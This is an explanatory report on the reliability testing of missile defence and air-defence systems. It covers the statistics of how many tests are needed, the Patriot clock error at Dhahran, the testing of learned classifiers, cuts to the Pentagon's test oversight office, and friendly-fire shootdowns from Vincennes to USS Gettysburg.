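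Suppose each interceptor hits with probability R and the attempts are independent. The chance of n hits in a row is then Rⁿ. Ten hits in a row sound impressive, but an interceptor that hits only 80% of the time would manage them about once in nine tries. To claim a reliability of R, testers need so many trials that a worse interceptor would almost certainly have missed at least once. Let C be the confidence they want, so that 1 − C is the risk they accept of a lucky run misleading them. They need Rⁿ to be no larger than 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

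n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln R

rounded up to a whole number. These are the trials required, all of which must succeed:

| Reliability claimed | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A confidence of 95% means that an interceptor worse than claimed would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the tests. This is different from a 95% chance that the claim is true. That chance also depends on how plausible the claim was before the tests, just as the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was.

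A good interceptor can also easily fail the test. One that works 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of hitting 29 times in a row. Testers can decide in advance to allow one miss, but they then need 46 trials to support the same claim of 90% reliability.

### Failures too rare to test for

Warning software runs all the time, so engineers count its failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when T is about 3 ÷ λ, so a test must run that long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ. If a warning system is claimed to produce a false double report, from satellites and radar together, only once in 1,000 years, it would have to run for about 3,000 years without one before its record alone could support the claim.

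*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, argues that testing cannot practically establish that critical aircraft software is reliable enough. Engineers often require that a critical flight system fail no more than once in a billion hours. Supporting a claim that a system meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years. Butler and Finelli found that methods that extrapolate from the falling rate of errors during debugging also need impractically long tests.

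Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Like Parnas's, it concerns the evidence for a program's reliability, not the program's quality. Engineers who know only that a program has run for a year without failing should give it roughly an even chance of running another year without failure. Careful development and mathematical proof can justify more confidence, but nobody has a good way to say how much more.

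### Twenty-seven programs with some of the same mistakes

Engineers might hope to avoid these enormous tests by combining several programs. If three teams each write a program that fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion uses. Each program would need only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate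 reference program.

Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same geometry mistake. They compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once a computer rounds the numbers.

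Critics objected that students are not professional programmers, and the rate of shared failures would probably differ elsewhere. The result still refutes the idea that separate teams guarantee independent failures. In a companion study, Knight and Leveson found that voting among three versions cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 19, far less than multiplying three small failure probabilities would predict. Suppose each program fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion uses, but if 1% of each program's failures come from inputs that make all three fail, they fail together once in 100,000.

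### Eleven intercepts in twenty tests

GMD's record of 11 hits in 20 tests gives a best estimate of 55% for p, with a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 77%. Twenty tests would produce 11 or more hits only about 2.5% of the time if p were 32%, and 11 or fewer about as rarely if p were 77%. If misses are independent, a salvo of four interceptors per warhead would stop 79% of warheads at the low end of the interval and 99.7% at the high end.

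More tests would narrow the interval only slowly. The American Physical Society panel puts the cost of each test at $200 million to $300 million. Estimating p to within five percentage points would take about 380 tests and cost $76 billion to $114 billion. The agency also has few interceptors to spare for tests. By comparison, the US Navy tested its Trident II nuclear missile dozens of times before deployment and still tests it about five times a year.

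The calculation treats all 20 tests as trials of the same weapon, although they span 25 years and several versions of the interceptor. Engineers fixed faults between versions, so the newer interceptors may well succeed more than 55% of the time. All four intercept tests from 2014 to 2023 succeeded, but by the sample-size formula, that supports only a claim that the success rate is at least 47%, at 95% confidence.

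The interval also applies only to the conditions of the tests, which favoured the defence. The crews worked to a script, with no unannounced target launches. In every successful test, the timing gave the kill vehicle a sunlit target against a dark background. When there were decoys, they were much brighter or dimmer than the mock warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. Only two tests used targets that imitated the warheads of intercontinental missiles. No test has included a salvo of attacking missiles, and the only salvo of interceptors consisted of two.

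The panel thinks cost is not the only reason for this. Tests are the most visible sign of what the system can do, and the Missile Defense Agency, which runs them, says they also discourage other countries from acquiring missiles. A public failure is therefore embarrassing, even if engineers learn more from it than from another success.

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is more favourable. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers the fiscal year to September 2025, repeats its finding that GMD "has demonstrated the capability" to defend the country against a few missiles with simple countermeasures. A system can demonstrate a capability by succeeding a few times, and the finding gives no probability of success. It is compatible with a p of 55%, and also with DOT&E's complaint in the same chapter that the agency often designs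 flight tests to show off one new feature rather than to imitate combat.

GMD's test record has grown little recently. On 11 December 2023 an interceptor hit an intermediate-range target that, according to Janes, a C-17 transport aircraft had launched over the Pacific. The booster flew for the first time without igniting its third stage. The Missile Defense Agency's *Flight Test Ground Based Midcourse Defense-12 (FTG-12)* (2023) presents this as a way to engage threats faster. This is useful because releasing the kill vehicle earlier gives the crew more choice about where to intercept. Northrop Grumman, which makes the boosters, called the test "the program's final slated flight test". In June 2025 the new radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile and passed the data to GMD, which then only simulated an intercept.

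GMD's next interceptor has no flight record of its own. It was still awaiting its design review in August 2026, Novelly reported. The Pentagon plans to buy 21 for deployment and ten for testing. If all ten test interceptors hit their targets, the results will support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the interceptor hits at least 74% of the time.

### Dhahran: a fault that needed a hundred hours

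On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the area but never fired. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), GAO traced the failure to the battery's clock.

The clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, the digits of 0.1 go on forever, as those of one third do in decimal. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, which made its value too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the calculated time was about 0.34 seconds too low.

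This matters because, after the radar first detects an object, Patriot's software looks for it again only in a limited area around its predicted position, called the range gate. If the object appears there, Patriot goes on tracking it. If not, the software treats the first detection as a mistake. A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in a third of a second. GAO calculated how the range gate drifted:

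| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the area where Patriot's radar searched for a target had shifted far enough for the system to lose a Scud. At Dhahran, the radar detected the missile, then searched for it in the wrong place and stopped tracking it.

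*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), by the numerical analyst Robert Skeel, traces the harm done by Patriot's clock error to an incomplete software change. The prediction depends on the time between two radar readings, so subtracting one reading from the other would cancel most of a steady clock error. When programmers adapted Patriot for fast missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time but did not use it everywhere it was needed. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the partial change made the prediction worse.

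On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted noticeably after eight hours of running. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock and taken about a minute. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

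A system's operating profile is the range of conditions and inputs under which it is tested or used. Patriot's designers expected it to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, moving often and running for a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in one place, ran for days and faced much faster targets. Suppose testers had run Patriot 1,000 times for eight hours each and it had tracked a missile successfully every time. They could have claimed at least 99.7% reliability for eight-hour runs at 95% confidence, but they would not have measured its reliability in the hundredth hour of a run.

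Testing each condition separately would not have been enough either, because the failure occurred only when a battery tracked a fast missile after a long run. A 100-hour run without a target would show no fault, and neither would tracking a fast missile just after starting. Even ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination 29 times would take nearly 30,000 trials. Testers therefore have to guess which combinations matter, and at Dhahran the guess about running time was wrong.

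### What simulation adds

Simulation lets engineers test many more combinations of conditions than they can afford to test in flight, including some that they cannot test any other way. Safety rules prevent the Missile Defense Agency from flying a complete engagement along the path of a real attack with the sensors it would use in war, and no one will set off nuclear explosions to test their effects on the radars.

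Running more simulated intercepts reduces the error due to chance but does not correct wrong assumptions in the simulation. If 95% of a million simulated intercepts succeed, the margin of error is only about 0.04 percentage points. But if the simulated decoys are easier to recognise than real ones, the true success rate might be 60%, and another million runs would still give about 95%.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for a rigorous statistical comparison of simulations with physical tests. Counting hits is a poor way to make this comparison, because ten hits in ten flights would be unsurprising if the probability of a hit were 95%, but would also happen 11% of the time if it were 80%. A flight test checks a simulation much more strongly if engineers use the simulation to predict details beforehand, such as how bright each object will look second by second and how far the kill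 vehicle will pass from its aiming point. One flight then tests thousands of predictions, although they all concern the same flight. If the predictions are right, engineers have reason to trust the simulation in conditions close to those of the flights, and less reason as conditions differ more.

The missile defence models do not meet this standard. According to the American Physical Society panel, they relied in earlier years on optimistic assumptions about GMD's performance, and the agency had built its own models of enemy missiles without having the defence intelligence service validate them. By 2025 independent reviewers had approved more of the models, but DOT&E still found no approved model of Patriot and no validated model of the debris after an intercept. Debris matters because a second interceptor may have to find a surviving warhead among it. DOT&E also objected that in fiscal 2024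 the agency had stopped paying for a digital simulation of the whole system. It said nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

GMD has never been used against a real attack, but combat provides better evidence for the shorter-range defences. The agency analysed their performance in real attacks during fiscal 2025 and used the results to improve software and choose features for future tests. However, the test office, which judges the systems, does not have access to the army's data on how well Patriot has performed in defending Ukraine.

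### Testing software that learns

The sample-size formula still works for a learned component, such as a neural network trained to tell warheads from decoys, provided the test cases are independent random draws from the operating profile. Developers can run a network on a million images overnight, so they seldom lack trials, but it is difficult to get images that meet that condition.

Testers can also easily overcount trials. Suppose 20 flight tests each yield 500 infrared images, and a network labels all 10,000 correctly. Treating every image as a separate trial would support a claim of at least 99.97% reliability at 95% confidence. But images from one flight show the same objects under the same light, so if the network gets one right, it will probably get the rest right too. Counting each flight as one trial supports a claim of at least 86% at the same confidence. The justified figure lies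 somewhere between the two, and for a new type of decoy it is probably much closer to 86%.

A small change in how test images are collected can affect a classifier's score more than the number of images does. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the researchers thought its photographs were slightly harder. Today's classifiers are much better, but the experiment is about whether a test score still holds when conditions change slightly. The researchers were not trying to fool the classifiers, whereas an enemy designing decoys would be.

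Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, so its past successes in tests become weaker evidence of its reliability. When programmers change one part of an ordinary program, they can sometimes show that the change cannot affect other parts, and keep the old test results for those. If developers retrain a network on the cases it got wrong, those cases are also no longer a fair test.

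Learned components have one advantage, which is that developers can run them silently beside a human crew, with no power to fire, and compare their judgements with what later turns out to be true. NORAD held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979. If a network handled that many similar events without raising a false alarm, the result would support a claim that it handles 99.8% of such events correctly. The trial would not measure how often the network misses a real attack, since none of the events was one, and its results would apply to a calm year rather than a crisis.

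### Golden Dome and the tracking satellites

The Pentagon disclosed Golden Dome's first large software tests in August 2026, including one held in June at White Sands in New Mexico. DefenseScoop reported that Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, described the tests as larger than any the military had tried before. Officials called the results promising but published no numbers.

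Gibson also said, "We want to learn where failure is so we can build to success". This is a sensible aim for early tests, but it differs from measuring reliability. Testers who look for failures choose the hardest cases, so the share that fail overstates how often the system would fail in normal use. After engineers repair the faults, the earlier results describe a version that no longer exists. To estimate reliability, testers have to stop changing the software and draw cases from the operating profile. Even then, two complete successes would show only that reliability is at least 22%, at 95% confidence, although each test presumably included many smaller trials of single links. Gibson planned bigger tests over the following year, if Congress provided the money.

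The Space Development Agency is buying satellites faster than it can learn from them. It plans to put at least 300 to 500 in low orbit to detect and track missiles, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal 2029. It orders a new group every two years, and each satellite lasts about five years. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the agency had overestimated how ready some of its technology was, including the spacecraft, and had kept awarding contracts for new groups "irrespective of satellite performance". Military commands said they knew too little about which capabilities they would receive and when.

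There is a case for the fast schedule. The older warning satellites are tempting targets because they are few and valuable, whereas losing one of several hundred would matter little. Frequent replacement also lets engineers correct mistakes. A large fleet accumulates operating time quickly, with 300 satellites running for a combined total of about 2.6 million hours a year. If a certain kind of breakdown never occurred in that time, the agency could claim a failure rate for it below about one in 900,000 hours.

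That calculation does not cover a common-cause failure, such as a software error that appears only when many missiles rise at once. The background also moves quickly past a satellite in low orbit, which makes it harder to separate a missile's heat from clutter. If the agency orders the next group of satellites before confirming that the last group can do this, both may contain the same flaw.

Other weapons programmes take the same risk. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. GAO recommended that programmes mature their technology first or develop it separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

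### Who checks the testers

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons developed without realistic tests. The office approves test plans and reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, so its evaluators do not answer to a weapon's developers. In December 2024 it rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because the plan lacked flight-test resources. The agency has since received money to replace one of the ships it needs for those tests and part of the money to replace a second, which settled one of the main objections.

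Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in May 2025. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the expected saving at $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome's testing had partly prompted the decision. The order does not give this reason.

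Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times gives 126 authorised civilian posts, while the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people working there, including 82 civilians. All three report that the order left 30 civilian posts. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45. The group responsible for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 posts to three, then rose to nine.

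The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because the office combined several entries. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. For about two months, they also had trouble accessing test data that a contractor had managed.

It is too early to see the effect of the cuts in the results, because they came two thirds of the way through fiscal 2025. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it reported for that year, much the same share as in the previous nine years. Its staff observed five of the 22 missile defence tests and exercises listed for the year, three of 14 before June and two of eight afterwards, so attendance was low even before the cuts. They did not observe the simulated GMD intercept in June 2025.

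Outsiders are now less able to check the findings for themselves. The office published its report for fiscal 2025 in March 2026, but by 31 July it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter of protest published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, the Democrats who led the protest (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), asked Hegseth to restore the reports, which contained both the favourable finding on GMD and the list of conditions that the agency had not yet tested.

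## How air defences shoot at friendly and civilian aircraft

Hit rates in flight tests do not show how often a crew will fire at the wrong aircraft. Air defences operate in the same airspace as airliners and friendly military aircraft, and the friendly military aircraft usually far outnumber the enemy's. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, according to a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Patriot batteries also destroyed two friendly aircraft by mistake. That was about one loss per 20,000 sorties, but two of Patriot's eleven engagements.

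### How a track gets its identity

A radar measures where an object is and how it moves, but not whose it is. Crews and computers have to infer that from several clues, and each clue can mislead them:

| Clue | What it can indicate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, height and heading | A missile flies fast and straight at its target, while an airliner climbs and then cruises | A fighter returning to its base or carrier also heads straight for the defences |
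| Flight corridors | Airliners follow published airways, and planners give military aircraft routes home | The flight is late, the pilot strays, or the crew never received the plan |
| IFF replies | A valid reply shows that the aircraft is friendly or civilian | A friend's reply is missing, or the crew matches a reply to the wrong aircraft |
| Radar emissions | Each type of aircraft has a recognisable radar signal | The pilot has switched the radar off, or the operator's report does not get through |
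| Data from other units | Another ship or aircraft may already know what the track is | The link drops out, or one unit's mistake spreads to the rest |

IFF has several modes. In Mode 3, civilian and military aircraft both answer a radio query with a four-digit number. Mode 2 is only for military aircraft. Modes 4 and 5 use encryption, so an enemy cannot easily fake a reply. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains that Western systems change their codes on a schedule. A friendly aircraft with an expired code therefore looks the same as an enemy. So does one whose reply reaches a ship but is held up in the ship's computers.

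American and allied forces also share data over Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft automatically broadcast their position and identity. Some warships can combine their raw radar measurements through a second network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC).

Classification rules turn these clues into a label. For example, a crew might tell the computer to mark an object as a possible missile if it is within 40 kilometres, flies towards the ship at more than 800 kilometres an hour and does not answer IFF. The rule treats a missing reply as evidence of an enemy, but that evidence is weaker if the IFF equipment is faulty.

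Suppose that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer the ship's identification signal when the ship's equipment works, and that none answer when it is broken. Enemies never answer. On a quiet patrol, 990 friendly aircraft and 10 enemies approach the ship. During a raid, 10 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles approach.

| | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Chance that a silent track is an enemy |
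|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, IFF working | 20 | 10 | 34% |
| Patrol, IFF broken | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Raid, IFF working | 0.2 | 10 | 98% |
| Raid, IFF broken | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A crew that does not know its IFF has failed will read the last row as if it were the one above.

### Standing orders and other safeguards

In both semi-automatic and automatic mode, standing orders restrict which tracks a Patriot or Aegis crew may shoot at. American and NATO forces use three such orders. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. An unidentified aircraft is therefore a legitimate target only under "weapons free".

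Self-defence is an exception to all three, so a battery with orders not to shoot at aircraft may still shoot at a missile diving towards its radar. If the computer labels an aircraft as a missile, the order no longer protects that aircraft.

Some safeguards are built into the weapon. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before launching a missile and does not fire if it gets a valid encrypted reply. This safeguard can prevent many mistakes, but only if the reply gets through, so it gives no protection when the equipment that handles replies breaks down.

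The last safeguard is a senior officer. American carrier groups use "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. This saves time, but if the superior is confused or too slow to intervene, the subordinate still fires.

### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's investigation. His team could compare the crew's memories with the data the ship's Aegis system had recorded.

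Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 a.m., 27 minutes late. Iranian fighters also used the airport. The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and turning sharply at high speed. Its crew labelled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy", as was usual for aircraft from that airport.

An operator queried the aircraft and read a Mode 2 reply, which he associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. To read replies, he had to place a small window over the aircraft on his screen, and the window did not move with the aircraft. He had left it over the airport, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft there. The report of an F-14 spread quickly over the ship's internal voice network. The crew checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand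 to acknowledge this.

By the time Rogers fired, the crew's picture of the aircraft was quite different from the recorded data:

| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing through about 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots, normal for a climbing airliner | Faster, and increasing |
| IFF | A civilian code only | A military code linked to F-14s |
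| Route | Inside the airway, a few miles from its centre | Suspiciously far from the centre |

The displays made these mistakes easier. The large screens showed each aircraft's heading and speed, but its height appeared as a number on a small separate screen. An operator had to remember the previous figure to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

Fogarty attributed the false reports to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit new data to the attack they expect. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma discussed another possible cause, the reuse of a track number, in a 2001 article on data quality. Vincennes had first numbered the track 4474, but the network replaced this with another ship's number, 4131, and later gave 4474 to an American jet far away. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have got the jet's height and speed. This could explain why someone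 reported a descent without misreading anything, but it does not explain the IFF mistake.

The procedure allowed Rogers to fire based on his belief that the aircraft was hostile. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The navy afterwards made clear that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Rogers told his superior that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, and his superior told him to warn it first. Most of the warnings went out on a military channel that the airliner could not receive. Those on the civilian distress channel addressed an unidentified Iranian aircraft, and the airliner's pilots may not have realised that the warnings were meant for them.

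Rogers held his fire when the airliner came within 20 miles and launched two missiles at about ten miles, some seven minutes after it had taken off. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Better information was available on the nearby frigate USS Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, later wrote that he had watched the same track and judged it harmless because it was climbing and not using a fighter's radar.

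### Patriot's two mistakes in 2003

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found in 2004 that Patriot had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for recognising such missiles had to cover the many types in use around the world, so they were broad enough to match the Tornado as it descended towards an airfield near the battery.

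The Patriot battery sent the Tornado an IFF query and got no answer. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without the aircrew noticing. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simple unencrypted mode that might have provided a second check. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery was working alone and had no access to the wider air picture.

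The soldiers therefore believed that a missile was about to hit their radar, and the rules let them fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, not on the threats likely in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. An Iraqi anti-radiation missile would have needed an aircraft to launch it, and Iraq's air force never took off during the war. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

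The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 on 2 April was firing at a false missile track produced by radar interference, and nobody had misidentified the jet. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready" as a precaution. But Patriot was in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby setting was keeping it from firing. It fired as soon as the soldiers obeyed, and an interceptor killed the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

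The display showed a false ballistic missile track, and the crew believed it was real. The procedure let a readiness order act as an order to fire. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query to the false track would not have helped, because no aircraft was there to answer it.

The Defense Science Board found that IFF had performed badly in training exercises well before the war, and that crews had learned to trust Patriot's largely automatic operation. It recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that with so many batteries tracking so many flights, even a very rare fault was likely to cause an accident eventually.

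### USS Gettysburg fires on its own carrier's jets

On the night of 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s that were about to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

The US Navy released a heavily redacted report on the incident in December 2025. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the report mainly found too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier's group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people speaking up firmly when something looks wrong).

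The cruiser Gettysburg ran the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had earlier cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg took no part in planning that night's strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

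Air Force Times gives the sequence in Greenwich time, three hours behind local time. The strikes began at about 5 p.m., and Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser thought every friendly aircraft had landed.

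Meanwhile, the group was losing other sources of information. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser was landing its helicopter and had to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before it fired. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty. Gettysburg's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks, sometimes displaying old replies or not matching replies to the tracks from CEC. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who then took over the watch did not know about the IFF fault.

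The returning jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", which was accurate because the ship's systems had not identified them. The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles like the ones the Houthis had been firing. The crew also had what the investigators called an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. If both had been working and all the friendly jets had landed, an unknown object approaching the ships would very probably have been hostile.

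Eyer writes that the group was under attack that night and that its ships had orders to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". These orders allowed the crew to fire at an unknown track but did not require it to ignore other evidence. The report found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly.

Eyer, who wrote before the navy released its findings and relied on unnamed informants, reports that one operator had received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. According to the same account, another operator recognised the jet's radar signal but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier also said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to notice. The published findings support parts of this account,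 though not every detail. They mention trouble with IFF, CEC and the position messages on Link 16, and calls to cease fire that people ignored or did not hear.

The warnings became clearer after Gettysburg launched its first missile. At 11:25 p.m. the carrier group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Gettysburg launched its second missile about a minute after the first, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

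The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes their finding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and reports that they criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. But they also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group.

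The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the IFF malfunction. The navy's later repairs suggest that the equipment mattered, including software that replacing a captain would not have fixed. Officials told TWZ and other reporters that they had found the same IFF problem on other ships, and that the navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The navy also began 15 training initiatives.

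### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from the American command for the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

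Missile batteries on the ground were probably not responsible, although the term "air defences" suggests them. The next day, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that experts who studied footage thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. If so, a pilot made the mistake, and the case is poor evidence about automated ground systems.

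The inquiry has not publicly explained why the Kuwaiti side misidentified the jets. Valduga said in September 2026 that it was still open, and in October the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed the three losses as friendly fire without giving a cause. It is not known whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF, then identify it by sight if there is no friendly reply. He said that even an aircraft that does not reply is not a target unless it shows hostile intent.

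Kuwait's forces had good reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. TWZ reports that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian strike aircraft that same week. The loss of three jets in one incident suggests a common cause, such as one pilot misidentifying the whole formation, though no published finding confirms this.

Another American fighter, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and the pilot survived. CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is adopting "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire".

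### Better identification or more time?

The four shootdowns with known causes would have needed different remedies:

| | Would better identification have stopped it? | Would a slower procedure have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Very probably, if the screens had shown the climb and tied each IFF reply to the right aircraft | Perhaps, if the crew had used the time to check the height or ask Sides |
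| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, with working IFF, or probably with a link to the wider air picture | Probably, according to the British inquiry |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not by IFF, but comparing data from radars at different places might have exposed the false missile | Probably, if firing had needed a separate order |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes, with working IFF or Link 16 | Probably, since other people already knew that the jets were friendly |

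Better identification has the great advantage of not delaying the defenders during an attack. But identification equipment can fail, and aboard the Gettysburg it failed without the watch team knowing. A slower procedure can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw, but only if someone uses the delay to look for contrary evidence. Rogers waited while the aircraft approached from 20 miles to about ten, but the crew still did not realise their mistake.

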